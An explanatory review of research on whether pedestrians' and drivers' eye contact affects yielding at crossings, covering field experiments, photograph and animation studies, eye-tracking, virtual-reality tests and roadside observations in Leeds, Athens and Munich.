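Only 10 of the 3,000 drivers stopped, 3 when the student looked at them and 7 when the student did not. The student was not trying to cross, so drivers had little reason to stop, but they could not know that. The look made drivers more careful but did not make them yield.

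People who teach blind students to cross streets disagree about whether the students should turn their faces towards drivers. Bourquin and colleagues studied the question in Kalamazoo, Michigan. One of the researchers posed as a blind pedestrian with a long white cane and either faced the way he meant to walk or turned his head towards the car.

At two junctions with traffic lights, 60% of drivers turning right yielded when he only displayed the cane, and 40% yielded when he also turned his face towards the car. At the entry to a roundabout, 35% yielded to the cane alone and 29% to the cane and turned face. At the exit, 10% yielded in both cases. None of the differences was statistically significant.

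These experiments were small, with 20 trials for each behaviour at the lights. The researchers calculated that the roundabout tests had a 48% chance of detecting a moderate effect. A difference as large as the one in France would count as small on their scale, so the tests could easily have missed it. The researchers also note that their pedestrian behaved as if he could not see the drivers, and that real eye contact might work differently.

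Movement changed the drivers' behaviour. At the roundabout exit, 10% of drivers yielded to the cane alone, 65% yielded when the pedestrian held up a hand, and all of them yielded when he took one step into the gutter while swinging the cane. Turning his face to the car as well made no significant difference with either movement.

### Judging photographs

Poulter and colleagues studied side roads, so theirs is the closest of these studies to an unmarked intersection. Drivers judged photographs, and 295 of them, chosen at random, saw a waiting woman who looked either straight ahead or over her shoulder towards them. The researchers also varied whether the road had a "simple footway crossing" (two painted lines across the road, which give no legal priority) and whether a sign warned of pedestrians.

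Each driver saw 32 photographs for 1.5 seconds each, which the researchers estimated was long enough for four or five eye fixations. After each photograph, the driver rated how likely they were to give way, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 6 ("very likely"). The average rating was 4.54 when the woman looked ahead and 4.56 when she looked towards the driver.

Unlike the null results in Michigan, this one is precise. Every driver rated both kinds of photograph, and with 295 drivers an average effect of much more than a tenth of a point would have shown up. But the average conceals an interaction, meaning that the effect of her gaze depended on what else was in the picture. These are the mean ratings:

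| Side road | Looking ahead | Looking towards driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lines, no sign | 3.84 | 3.96 | +0.12 |
| Two lines, no sign | 4.44 | 4.48 | +0.04 |
| No lines, warning sign | 4.81 | 4.65 | −0.16 |
| Two lines, warning sign | 5.07 | 5.17 | +0.10 |

The interaction was highly significant, so the drivers had evidently noticed which way she was looking, but it is hard to make sense of. Where there was a sign but no lines, they were a little more willing to yield if she wasn't looking at them, as in the 1975 experiment. In the other three cases, her look made them slightly more willing to yield or made almost no difference. All four differences are tiny compared with the effect of the sign, which raised willingness to yield by almost a whole point on a road without lines when she looked ahead.

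The drivers also said who had the right of way. They were very slightly more inclined to give it to the woman when she looked ahead (4.22 on a similar scale) than when she looked towards them (4.18). The difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it runs against the idea that people claim priority by looking at drivers.

The other 289 drivers saw the same woman either waiting at the kerb or stepping into the road. Stepping out raised the rating from 4.69 to 5.36, and the effect again depended on the surroundings. Where white bars crossed the side road, drivers were already willing to yield to a waiting pedestrian, and her step added 0.2 to 0.4 of a point. Where the road was bare, it added 1.3 points for a driver turning left and 0.8 for one turning right across the oncoming lane.

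Poulter and colleagues think the still images probably explain why gaze had no overall effect. A person in a photograph cannot make eye contact with the driver, and a glance that a driver might notice over several seconds of approach is easy to miss in one and a half. They add that they compared two head positions, whereas the French helpers faced the car throughout and changed only where they looked. Both points are fair, but a step had a large effect even in still images.

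Without lines or a sign, the average rating for giving way to a waiting pedestrian was just under 4 ("slightly likely"), but most of the turning drivers in the London study by O'Toole, Christie and Poulter (2025), *Driver compliance with the 2022 UK highway code rule on giving way*, did not give way. If people overstate their willingness to yield by the same amount whether or not the pedestrian looks at them, the comparison between the two conditions is still valid. But if a direct look makes it embarrassing to drive on, as the argument about common knowledge suggests, photographs are a poor way to test the effect, because people don't feel embarrassed in front of a photograph.

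### Waiting and walking

The studies differ in so many ways that they do not really contradict one another.

| Study | Pedestrian | Place | What researchers recorded | Effect of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Started to cross | Marked and unmarked crossings | Change in speed | Less slowing |
| Guéguen and colleagues (2015) | Waited, then crossed if the car stopped | Marked crossings | Whether the car stopped | More stopping |
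| Ren and colleagues | Stood and never crossed | Two-lane road | Where the car began to slow | Earlier slowing, hardly any stopping |
| Bourquin and colleagues | Held a white cane | Traffic lights and a roundabout | Whether the driver yielded | None detected |
| Poulter and colleagues | Waited, in a photograph | Side roads | Stated likelihood of yielding | None overall |

The most plausible explanation is that when a pedestrian looks at an approaching car, the driver learns that the person probably wants to cross. Without the look, the driver does not know whether someone standing at the kerb is about to cross, waiting for a friend or reading a shop sign. This could be why more drivers stopped in France, and why drivers in Beijing lifted their foot off the accelerator sooner.

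Once a pedestrian is walking into the road, the driver already knows they intend to cross, but may not know whether they have noticed the car. If the pedestrian looks at the driver, the driver can infer that they have seen the car and can presumably look after themselves. If the pedestrian's head is down, the driver can infer that avoiding a collision is up to the driver. A look could therefore make drivers more likely to stop for a pedestrian who is waiting but less likely to slow for one who is already crossing.

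On this account, drivers in Michigan who saw someone with a white cane at the edge of the road could already guess that the person wanted to cross and could not see the car, so a turned head changed neither guess very much.

The explanation fits the results but hasn't been tested, because nobody in these five studies varied stepping out and looking at the driver together. The pedestrians in the 1975 experiment always set off, and the helpers in France always waited. Poulter and colleagues varied the step and the look in separate sets of photographs, which they showed to separate groups of drivers. A test would need the same pedestrians at the same side road, standing in some trials and stepping out in others, and looking at the driver in half of each.

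Crossing markings may also matter. At French zebra crossings, a pedestrian's stare may remind drivers of a duty to yield that many do not accept at an unmarked side road. Katz and colleagues included unmarked crossings and found that drivers slowed less there, regardless of who was crossing.

Evidence from ordinary pedestrians, rather than trained helpers, does not settle the question either. Poulter and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zafri and colleagues in which drivers were more likely to yield to pedestrians whose faces were turned towards the vehicle. But people who turn to face a car may also be the ones about to step out, and drivers have responded to stepping out in every study that tested it.

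### Whether a stare is an order

Guéguen and colleagues offered two explanations for their result. Drivers might take eye contact as a wordless order to stop, or eye contact might make the two strangers friendlier toward each other. Some older experiments are relevant to the first explanation.

In *The Stare as a Stimulus to Flight in Human Subjects* (1972), Ellsworth, Carlsmith and Henson reported that drivers waiting at a red light left faster when it changed if somebody had stared at them. The person staring stood on the corner or sat on a scooter at the junction, and the researchers timed how quickly each driver left, according to Gizmodo's *The Many Creepy Experiments That Involved Staring At People*. Pedestrians also crossed the road faster when someone on the other side was staring at them, according to PsyBlog's *Stop Staring at Me!*.

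These drivers moved off faster than usual, as if they wanted to get away. If a stare were an order to stop, they should have hesitated, or at least moved off no faster. But they had already stopped and were not being asked to do anything, so there was no order to obey. The experiment therefore rules out only the simple version of the idea, in which a stare by itself has the force of a command.

A wish to escape the stare does not explain the French result either. A driver can escape by driving on. Stopping prolongs the encounter, because the pedestrian then walks across in front of the car. If discomfort were all that mattered, staring should have made fewer drivers stop.

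The meaning of a stare seems to depend on what the person staring appears to need. In a second version of the experiment on foot, the woman who was staring dropped one of her shopping bags. The people she had stared at, who would otherwise have hurried past, were much more likely to help her pick it up than those she had only glanced at. Hitchhikers, whose raised thumbs show drivers what they want, also do better if they stare. Weird Universe's *Staring Hitchhikers* describes a 1974 experiment in which a man, a woman or a couple tried to get lifts at four places, and either held the driver's gaze for as long as possible or looked elsewhere. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this line of research, drivers stopped more than twice as often for those who stared.

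A pedestrian at a marked crossing is in a similar position to the hitchhiker. By standing at the stripes, the pedestrian is already asking drivers to stop, and the stare directs that request at one driver. The request then resembles an appeal, which the driver can refuse, more than an order.

Ren and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which Chris Kleinke found that looking at strangers made them more likely to grant a legitimate request and less likely to grant an illegitimate one. If the same holds on the road, a look could make drivers less likely to stop when they think the pedestrian should wait. The photographs of side roads give this idea little support. Drivers thought the woman had the least right to cross where there were no lines and no sign, and her look helped most there, though by only 0.12 of a point.

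## Whether pedestrians can see a driver's eyes, and what they do when they can

Those experiments tested how drivers respond to a pedestrian's look, but the advice to make eye contact also depends on whether the pedestrian can see the driver's eyes. In 2019, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Toyota reported that pedestrians usually can't, or can't in time to use what they see. In 2022, a group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands reported that people feel much safer about crossing when a driver looks at them. The findings are compatible because the MIT team tested what people can make out through a real windscreen, while the Delft team tested how people react to an unobstructed look.

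### Looking through the windscreen

For *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, the MIT and Toyota researchers photographed one car, a Lincoln saloon, from the eye height of a standing adult. They took pictures at six distances, from 5 to 30 metres, and in nine lighting conditions, including direct sun from either side, sunset, shade, glare and night. Each time they took one picture with the driver looking ahead, one with the driver looking at the camera and one with the seat empty.

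They then ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 180 people in each. Each person saw 12 photographs, two at each distance, all in the same lighting. In the first experiment, half the photographs had no driver, and participants had to say whether there was one. In the second, every photograph had a driver, and participants had to say whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera. In both, they could answer that they couldn't see.

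Pedestrians usually couldn't see the driver's eyes. In 71% of answers in the first experiment, participants said they couldn't see whether there was a driver. The share was about 60% at 10 metres and 90% at 25 metres. In 87% of answers in the second experiment, participants said they couldn't see where the driver was looking. That share was 60% even at 5 metres, roughly a car's length, and 91% at 15 metres.

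Many of those who thought they could see were mistaken. Participants who gave a definite answer were right about 80% of the time on whether there was a driver, but only 60% of the time on where the driver was looking. Guessing would be right half the time. If everyone who saw the driver's gaze answered correctly and everyone else guessed, a score of 60% means that one in five saw it (of every 100, 20 saw it and half of the other 80 guessed correctly). Only about an eighth of the answers in the second experiment were definite, so by this rough estimate participants saw where the driver was looking in fewer than 3% of cases.

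The photographs probably made the task too hard. Participants viewed them on their own screens, and a small laptop can't show all the detail in a high-resolution picture. A real pedestrian can move to see past a reflection, and can notice the driver's head turning. Participants also had little reason to peer at a dark windscreen when "I can't see" was an acceptable answer. The researchers used only one car, and they gave night and glare as much weight as shade.

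Better pictures would not have changed the result much at longer distances, though. The coloured part of the eye moves about 4 mm when a driver turns their eyes by 20 degrees. Seen from 15 metres, that movement covers just under a sixtieth of a degree, about the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve in good light with no glass in the way. A pedestrian might see the driver's head turn at that distance, but would struggle to see the eyes move.

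Before seeing the photographs, 66% of participants said they tried to make eye contact with the driver at a crosswalk without lights, as did 84% of pedestrians in an earlier study at a zebra crossing. The share who believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact fell from 79% before the photographs to 53% after. 104 people changed their answer from yes to no, and about a dozen must have changed from no to yes.

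The drop is hard to interpret, because people who have just failed to see into a dozen cars can guess which answer the researchers expect. The question also did not mention distance, so anyone thinking of a car already stopped in front of them could reasonably have answered yes both times.

### Whether the decision comes first

The MIT and Toyota researchers estimate that more than 99% of pedestrians would have started crossing before they could see the driver or the driver's gaze. A car at 25 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds. Somebody walking at 1.1 metres per second, a speed American traffic engineers use to design crossings, covers only 2.9 metres in that time, less than the width of most traffic lanes. So a pedestrian who means to cross ahead of a car that keeps its speed must set off while it is more than 30 metres away. At that distance, over 90% of people in the experiment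 couldn't see that there was a driver.

That estimate draws on *Exploration of Pedestrian Gap-Acceptance Behavior at Selected Locations* by Brewer, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2006). They recorded pedestrians at 42 sites in seven American states and measured the traffic gaps they crossed in. On the 11 approaches with enough data, the gap long enough for 85% of pedestrians ranged from 5.3 to 9.4 seconds and was longer on wider roads. At 25 mph, that corresponds to a car between 59 and 105 metres away. These gaps are long enough for most pedestrians, but the 99% estimate depends on how few would accept less than 2.7 seconds. That estimate is plausible mainly because a slower walker could not clear the lane in 2.7 seconds.

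Pedestrians may also look away about a second before they cross, according to comments by Josh Domeyer, one of the Toyota researchers, in the trade newsletter Driving Vision News. If a pedestrian caught the driver's eye at 15 metres, looked away and stepped out a second later, a car still doing 25 mph would be less than 4 metres away by then.

All this holds for pedestrians who cross in a gap, ahead of a car that doesn't slow down, but they don't need anything from the driver. Eye contact is supposed to help when one party has to yield. The MIT and Toyota researchers say they are concerned with that case, in which a car slows for a pedestrian where there is no crosswalk or signal, but their timing argument assumes a constant speed and so doesn't apply to it.

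Pedestrians often decide later than the argument implies. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) describes a pedestrian who pauses, and crosses in front of the car only after the driver has slowed. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* cites a study of a zebra crossing without lights, where 46% of pedestrians waited for vehicles to stop and another 18% waited for them to slow. Only 2% crossed without waiting for any response, and the other 34% had to wait because the vehicles did not give way. Few of these pedestrians can have decided while the car was 60 metres away, though people may wait for drivers more readily at a zebra crossing than on an unmarked road.

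According to research cited in *Stopping by looking* (Mok, Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2022), drivers approaching a crosswalk at 30 km/h also tend to decide late whether to yield, when they are less than 30 metres away. A pedestrian who waits to see what the driver does must therefore decide when the car is already that close.

Braking also gives the pedestrian more time to look. A car braking from 25 mph at 3 metres per second squared, which Mok and colleagues treat as the limit of comfort, takes 3.7 seconds and 21 metres to stop. If it stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian, it is within 15 metres of them for 2.8 seconds before it stops, compared with 1.3 seconds if it kept going at full speed. It then stays in front of them for as long as the driver is willing to wait. At 5 metres, participants in the photograph experiment said they could see where the driver was looking in about 40% of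 their answers, though some of those were guesses.

By the time the car is that close, the pedestrian can mostly tell from its braking whether the driver will yield. But a car turning into a side road may be slowing only for the corner, so a pedestrian a few metres away cannot tell why it has slowed. Looking at the driver through the windscreen could help, if the light allows it. The photograph experiment shows that even at this distance pedestrians will often fail to see the driver's eyes, but it does not show that eye contact is useless in this situation.

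### Animations of a driver who looks

*The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2022), a Delft study, tested how a driver's gaze affects how safe pedestrians feel when they can easily see it. The researchers recruited 2,000 people online and kept the data of 1,835, from 64 countries. Each person watched 13 short animations twice, from the position of a pedestrian at the kerb of a two-lane road. A small car approached from the left at 13 km/h. In 11 animations it braked gently, stood still for about five seconds and drove off, and in the other two it drove straight past. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross.

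The animations differed in when the driver turned his head towards the pedestrian and when he turned it back. Earlier experiments mostly compared a driver who looked at the pedestrian with one who was reading a newspaper or otherwise ignoring the road. In the Delft animations, the driver who didn't look at the pedestrian was watching the road, which is a fairer comparison. Strictly, the animations show a driver looking towards a pedestrian rather than eye contact, because he turned his head whether or not the participant was looking at him.

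The car's movement had the largest effect. People felt less and less safe as it approached, safer once it braked, and much less safe within about half a second after it started moving again. The driver's gaze affected how safe they felt mostly between the start of braking and the moment the car moved off again, and the effect depended on when the gaze began and ended.

| What the driver did | How participants responded |
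|---|---|
| Looked at them throughout | No difference before the car braked, then felt safer than with no look |
| Began to look as the car braked | Felt safer than with a continuous look |
| Began to look once the car had stopped | Felt slightly safer than with a continuous look |
| Looked away when the car stopped | Felt less safe than if he had never looked |
| Went on looking as the car drove off | Were slower to stop feeling safe |
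| Looked throughout, but the car never slowed | Little effect |

When the car came to a stop, 49.7% of participants were holding the key to show they felt safe if the driver had begun to look at them when he braked, compared with 31.3% if he had not yet looked. Even with that look, about half did not feel safe in front of the stopped car. The difference is the effect of a look at the best possible moment, though Onkhar and colleagues present it as the effect of eye contact. A continuous look had a smaller effect.

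A driver's look could also mislead people. They released the key later when the driver was still watching them as the car pulled away than when he had turned away. The researchers scored how well people judged each yielding car by averaging the percentage who held the key while the car was braking or stopped and the percentage who had released it as the car drove off. The average score was 62.6%, with a standard deviation of only 1.9 points between the animations. The timing of the look changed how safe people felt much more than how well they judged when to cross.

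The study also prompted participants to notice the driver's eyes. The researchers advertised it as "Eye contact in traffic", told participants that some drivers would make eye contact with them, and asked after each animation whether the driver had done so. Two earlier experiments described by Onkhar and colleagues suggest that such prompting matters. When 1,260 people looked at pictures of a junction from a cyclist's position and quickly decided whether to go or stop, a look from the driver made no difference. When another 1,086 people were also asked to rate features of the car, a look from the driver made them more willing to go.

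Even with this prompting, participants began to respond to the driver's look only when the car was 20 to 25 metres away, although his head turn was visible in the animation from about 50 metres. When the driver looked at them from the start and turned back to the road at 20 metres, 38% reported eye contact, compared with 16% when he never looked. The animated car, at 13 km/h, took nearly 7 seconds to cover 25 metres. A car at 25 mph takes 2.2 seconds, so participants had about three times as long to use what they saw as they would at that speed, and they saw it through a windscreen without glare. The researchers chose the low speed because they expected a look to matter more when the car's movement left some doubt, and they expect it to matter less at higher speeds.

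Their results also bear on Schelling's argument about looking away. Participants worried more when the driver looked at them and then turned back to the road than when he never looked, although in theory they should have worried less, since a driver who has looked has presumably seen them. Perhaps they took the turn back as a sign that he was about to go, or perhaps a moving head attracts more attention than a still one. If the first explanation is right, drivers can claim priority by openly looking away, without pretending that they have seen nobody.

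In a survey of 3,857 drivers about eye contact with other drivers, some said they avoid it on purpose, or act as if they haven't seen the other car, to get the right of way. *From sight to insight* (Onkhar, 2025), a doctoral thesis that also includes the animation study, describes the survey.

### Recording both people's eyes

Neither the photographs nor the animations involved two people making eye contact, which researchers can detect only by recording where both are looking at the same moment. *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2021) did this indoors with a parked car. An experimenter sat at the wheel while a dashboard camera tracked his eyes, and 30 participants took turns as the pedestrian, wearing eye-tracking glasses. They stood 5 metres ahead of the car and just to one side, or walked back and forth across an imaginary one-lane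 road in front of it. In half the trials they tried to make eye contact, and in the other half they looked at the body of the car.

The researchers counted it as eye contact when each person's gaze was within 4 degrees of the other's eyes. At 5 metres, 4 degrees is about 35 cm, so the definition covers any look at the face. Eye contact lasted about 0.9 seconds when the pedestrian was standing and 2.4 seconds during each crossing. The researchers told participants to hold the driver's gaze all the way across and back, but participants managed it only about half the time, partly because they had to turn round. The driver looked at them about 90% of the time.

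These durations come from people following instructions in front of a stationary car, so they don't show how often drivers and pedestrians make eye contact on real streets, or for how long. They do give a rough idea of the time it takes. A car at 25 mph covers its last 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, and a 0.9-second look would take up two-thirds of that.

The 4-degree limit also roughly matches how people judge whether someone is looking at them. Onkhar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people 5 metres from an animated face felt that it was looking at them even when its gaze missed them by up to 4 degrees. If this tolerance is similar at 15 metres, a driver looking at something a metre to one side of a pedestrian, such as a lamp post, could seem to be looking at the pedestrian. The pedestrian would then be unable to tell, just from seeing the driver's face clearly, whether the driver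 had noticed them.

In an earlier outdoor trial, the glasses tracked the wearer's eyes poorly, probably because of infrared light from the sun, and reflections on the windscreen made the driver hard to see. The researchers therefore ran the main experiment indoors, with the car parked out of the sun. Windscreen reflections are also one reason pedestrians find it difficult to make eye contact with drivers outdoors.

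### Making the driver's gaze visible

Mok and colleagues tested what happens when a pedestrian can see from a distance where the driver is looking. Seventeen pairs of people, one playing a driver and the other a pedestrian, met in virtual reality at a zebra crossing. The driver sat in an automated car approaching at city speed. In two of the three conditions, a coloured beam of light from the driver's eyes showed the pedestrian exactly where the driver was looking.

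In the "look to yield" condition, the car stopped if the driver looked at the pedestrian while the car was between about 25 and 14 metres away. In the "look away to yield" condition, a beam on the pedestrian meant that the car would keep going. The researchers explained both rules to the participants beforehand. In the third condition there was no beam, and the car stopped or drove on as programmed. Pedestrians held a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The table gives the percentage of time they held it, from when the car was 25 metres away until it had stopped or passed.

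| | No beam | Look to yield | Look away to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopped | 52.3 | 84.7 | 74.7 |
| Car drove on | 34.2 | 28.1 | 22.8 |

Under both rules, the beam helped pedestrians recognise when a car was going to stop. The small drop under the look-to-yield rule when the car drove on could be due to chance, as could the differences between the two rules. When another car was coming from the opposite side, the beam did not lead pedestrians to cross in front of that car. All participants did the trials without a beam first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but the researchers checked and found no major learning effect.

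The pedestrian did not need to see the driver's face, because the beam provided the information. The look also lacked the usual uncertainty about its meaning, because the rule fixed what the car would do. People use a driver's gaze when they can see it from 25 metres and rely on what the car will do next.

Most pedestrians and drivers also found "look to yield" the more natural rule. Of the 17 pedestrians, 14 ranked it first and none ranked "look away to yield" first. Ten of the 17 drivers preferred "look to yield", and three preferred the opposite. One pedestrian, standing in the beam when the rule was that the car would drive on, wrote, "I was thinking that it was my turn to cross." Even without being taught, people seem to read a driver's look as an offer to wait.

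Most participants preferred look to yield, but it is the more dangerous rule when a driver makes a mistake. Under look to yield, a driver who never notices the pedestrian drives on, as happened in 9 of the 136 trials in which drivers had instructions to stop the car. Under look away to yield, an inattentive driver's car would stop as a precaution, which is the researchers' argument for including that rule. In real traffic, look to yield would also stop the car whenever the driver glanced at someone on the pavement. Mok and colleagues suggest that the car might have to wait for a longer look before stopping, so that the length of the look would distinguish a signal from a glance.

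### Why the driver's eyes get the credit

Pedestrians may seldom see a driver's eyes in time, but many believe they rely on them, partly because they do look for them. In *Gaze patterns in pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2019), 26 people wore eye trackers while a driver approached, slowed down and yielded. They looked at their surroundings or the road ahead of the car when it was far away, and at the windscreen as it came closer. They did this even though, according to Onkhar and colleagues' account of the study, reflections and the dark interior made eye contact difficult. So people who say they look for the driver's eyes are probably right, but they may be wrong about what they learn from looking.

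The pedestrian probably sees the car begin to slow, concludes that the driver has noticed them, looks towards the driver's face, and then walks. The conclusion is usually correct, because most drivers who stop have seen the person they are stopping for. But the pedestrian drew it from the braking, and may later remember seeing it in the driver's eyes. The MIT and Toyota researchers also suggest that pedestrians may believe their look caused the car to stop, because the two happen close together.

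Experience does little to correct this belief, because pedestrians can credit eye contact when a driver stops and assume they failed to catch the driver's eye when the driver doesn't.

The MIT and Toyota researchers cite an influential 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often can't observe what caused their own choices and give a plausible reason instead. In one example, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as the reason. Pedestrians who say they crossed because "the driver saw me" are giving a similarly plausible reason, one that road-safety campaigns have taught people to give.

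The same researchers cite evidence that the wording of a question can change what people report, which applies to their own survey too. A person who had never thought about it might well say yes to "Do you try to make eye contact with the driver?" because yes seems the respectable answer.

None of these studies directly tested whether people mistake braking for eye contact, and the Delft animations do not support the idea. If braking created an impression of eye contact, participants should have reported it more often when the driver wasn't looking and the car yielded than when the driver wasn't looking and the car drove past. In both cases, between 15% and 20% wrongly reported eye contact. Onkhar and colleagues attribute these errors to guessing while the car was far away. But the animated driver was easy to see up close, and an illusion of eye contact could form more easily behind a dark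 or reflective windscreen. A direct test would use a real car with a hidden driver and ask pedestrians, right after it stopped for them, whether they had made eye contact.

Onkhar argues in the thesis that the illusion of eye contact may be enough. In this view, pedestrians want to feel noticed, and turning to look at the driver gives them that feeling even if they can't see the driver's eyes. Road users should then have eye contact for comfort, but they can cross without it by watching how the car moves.

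This is reasonable if the feeling comes after the braking, but dangerous if it comes first. Onkhar suggests that pedestrians who think they have made eye contact may feel that they have done their part and that safety is now up to the driver. The driver, who may have been checking the far kerb, doesn't know the pedestrian is relying on them. If the car is still moving, the pedestrian and driver may each be relying on the other to stop.

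## How drivers and pedestrians settled 701 crossings in Leeds, Athens and Munich

Lee and colleagues stood beside roads in Leeds, Athens and Munich and watched how drivers and pedestrians settled who went first. Photographs, animations and a parked car can show what a pedestrian is able to see, but not how people settle this in ordinary traffic. The researchers worked for interACT, a European Union project on how automated vehicles should communicate with the people around them, and wanted to know which human signals such a vehicle might have to replace.

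The study covered six sites without traffic lights. Three were junctions, one in each city. The others, all in Munich, were a traffic island, a zebra crossing, and a stretch of road where people crossed without a designated crossing. Drivers had priority everywhere except at the zebra crossing. The speed limit was 50 km/h, except on one of the two roads at the Munich junction, where it was 30 km/h.

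The observers worked in pairs on weekdays in November and December 2017, avoiding the rush hour because it was too hard to follow two individuals then. They picked out a pedestrian who seemed about to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. One observer watched the pedestrian and the other watched the driver, and they took turns describing aloud what each person did until the pedestrian reached the far side. Then they entered the events together in an app that listed 99 kinds of event, which the researchers later merged into 20. They made 989 observations and discarded 288 in which the pedestrian and the vehicle did not interact, which left 701. At the three junctions, a colleague also questioned 144 pedestrians right after they crossed.

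### Gestures, braking and stopping

No driver honked in any of the 701 interactions, and only two flashed their headlights, one in Leeds and one in Athens. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, while 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle or its driver.

The figure for drivers' gestures covers only 475 of the 701 interactions, because the observers could not record the driver's hands in the rest. They had no gesture data from the Munich road without a crossing. The unrecorded drivers may have gestured more or less often, but they would have had to behave very differently from the others for gestures to be common overall.

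Cars did respond to pedestrians by slowing or stopping, and how often they did so depended on the place.

| Site | Interactions | Driver slowed for the pedestrian | Driver stopped for the pedestrian | Pedestrian slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds junction | 200 | 30% | 7% | 85% |
| Athens junction | 211 | 17% | 9% | 56% |
| Munich junction | 107 | 21% | 21% | 78% |
| Munich traffic island | 87 | 11% | 10% | 99% |
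| Munich road without a crossing | 25 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Munich zebra crossing | 71 | 73% | 55% | 66% |

Across the five sites where drivers had priority, 20% of drivers slowed for the pedestrian and 10% stopped. Lee and colleagues give higher averages for these places, 25% and 17%, but their figures include the zebra crossing. On the road without a crossing, no driver slowed for any of the 25 pedestrians. With so few cases, the true share of drivers who slow there could be as high as about one in nine.

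The zebra crossing probably explains much of the difference between the two Munich sites, since it visibly gave pedestrians priority. But it was also by a shopping centre, where a third of the pedestrians looked over 60. The road without a crossing was near a university, and most pedestrians there were young adults. Drivers at the zebra crossing may have stopped partly because the people waiting were older.

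Many drivers slowed without stopping, which lets a pedestrian go first with less inconvenience to the driver than a full stop. Lee and colleagues conclude that it would be acceptable for automated vehicles to do the same. Their counts are evidence that human drivers do this, but not that pedestrians feel comfortable or stay safe when it happens. Earlier studies they cite have conflicting findings on whether pedestrians wait for a complete stop before crossing.

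### The category the observers dropped

The observers' original list of events included "clearly made eye contact", but they removed it after about a week of trial observations because they found it too difficult to establish with certainty. The study shows that gestures were rare at these sites, but not how often people made eye contact. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* showed in a photograph experiment that pedestrians also have trouble judging eye contact.

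The only figures on eye contact come from the questionnaire, in which 27% of pedestrians said they had used eye contact to show the driver they meant to cross, and 27% said the driver had returned it. If they were right, eye contact was several times as common as drivers' gestures, though most people still crossed without it. But they may have been wrong, because people can think they learned from a driver's eyes what they learned from seeing the car brake.

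About half of the pedestrians questioned in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. In Munich about a fifth said so, but only 14 people were questioned there.

Lee and colleagues also compared how much pedestrians relied on the vehicle and on the driver. They offered a list of seven kinds of information about the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, and a list of five about the driver, such as a nod or a hand gesture, and calculated what share of each list a person chose. In Leeds and Athens, pedestrians chose a significantly larger share of the vehicle list. This measure depends on how the researchers wrote the lists, because adding a signal that drivers rarely give would lower the share chosen from the driver list even if nobody behaved differently.

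Other researchers have gone further and concluded that eye contact matters little. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded videos of busy streets and found that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that eye contact played no major role. Camara, Giles and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting pedestrian road-crossing assertiveness for autonomous vehicle control*, reached a similar conclusion from 204 crossings at the same Leeds junction. But their observers found drivers' gestures hard to see and recorded little about them, and a driver's eyes are harder to see than a raised hand. These studies are much better evidence about gestures and movement than about eye contact.

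Toyota reported a similar experience in September 2025. More than a decade earlier, its safety researchers had started out assuming that drivers and pedestrians exchanged eye contact or other non-verbal cues, but these "turned out to be rare". They found that most pedestrians used the oncoming car's speed and the time it would take to arrive to judge whether it was safe to cross, and that they judged well. Toyota gives no figures, so it is impossible to tell how its researchers identified eye contact or how rarely they found it.

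### What the pedestrian's look does

Pedestrians look at the car almost every time, but they rarely gesture. Camara and colleagues searched their Leeds data for common short sequences of events. In the most common sequence of four, the car signalled a turn, the pedestrian began to cross, turned their head to the right, and looked at the vehicle. In Britain the nearest traffic comes from the right, so a careful person would look that way.

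Camara and colleagues suggest that turning the head also works as a signal, since drivers can see it more easily than eye movement.

The vehicle went first in 62% of the Leeds crossings, and was more likely to if the pedestrian had looked at it while approaching the road. This is consistent with Schelling's argument that a road user who looks loses the right of way, but the researchers did not control who looked. The danger of a fast car may have made pedestrians both look and wait, while those whose way was already clear had little need to look.

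The same problem affects the rest of the statistical model, which predicted who went first with up to 92% accuracy. It used events such as the pedestrian stepping back onto the pavement, which is closer to yielding itself than to a cause of yielding. A simpler method, a decision tree, was right only 58% of the time, slightly worse than guessing "vehicle" for all 204 crossings.

Josh Domeyer observes in Driving Vision News that pedestrians look away about a second before crossing, which also suggests that they look mainly to judge the car's speed and distance. They can look away once the car is slow enough or far enough off, but would have reason to keep watching until the first step if they were waiting for the driver's permission.

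### How a car's movement tells a pedestrian what the driver will do

Nearly everybody watches the car, so drivers can communicate by how they drive. Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces*, observed drivers and pedestrians at urban intersections and concluded that movement was central to how they communicated. They argue that drivers also use some movements as gestures, specifically to tell others something. Camara and colleagues list three patterns from this work: advancing, slowing early and stopping short.

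Slowing early works because the pedestrian can see the car losing speed while it is still some way off. Suppose two cars approach a pedestrian at 50 km/h and will stop at the same point. One driver brakes as late as is comfortable, at 3 metres per second squared, and needs 32 metres to stop. The other starts braking gently from 60 metres away. When both cars are 32 metres away, the first is still travelling at 50 km/h, and the pedestrian cannot tell it from a car whose driver has seen nobody. The second has slowed to about 37 km/h.

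Drivers seem to show pedestrians that they will yield by starting to stop early, without anyone teaching them to. Toyota's *How vehicles talk to pedestrians*, a 2020 summary of research by Domeyer and colleagues, reports that drivers typically begin stopping earlier and farther away for a pedestrian than for a stop sign. The difference could also be plain caution, because a pedestrian may step out early.

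A car that stops several metres before it has to suggests that the driver is yielding, since the gap would be pointless if they meant to go on. A car that stops right at the pedestrian's path could set off again at any moment. According to Toyota, drivers often creep forward to show that they intend to proceed, and a pedestrian on the kerb can see this even when the windscreen is dark.

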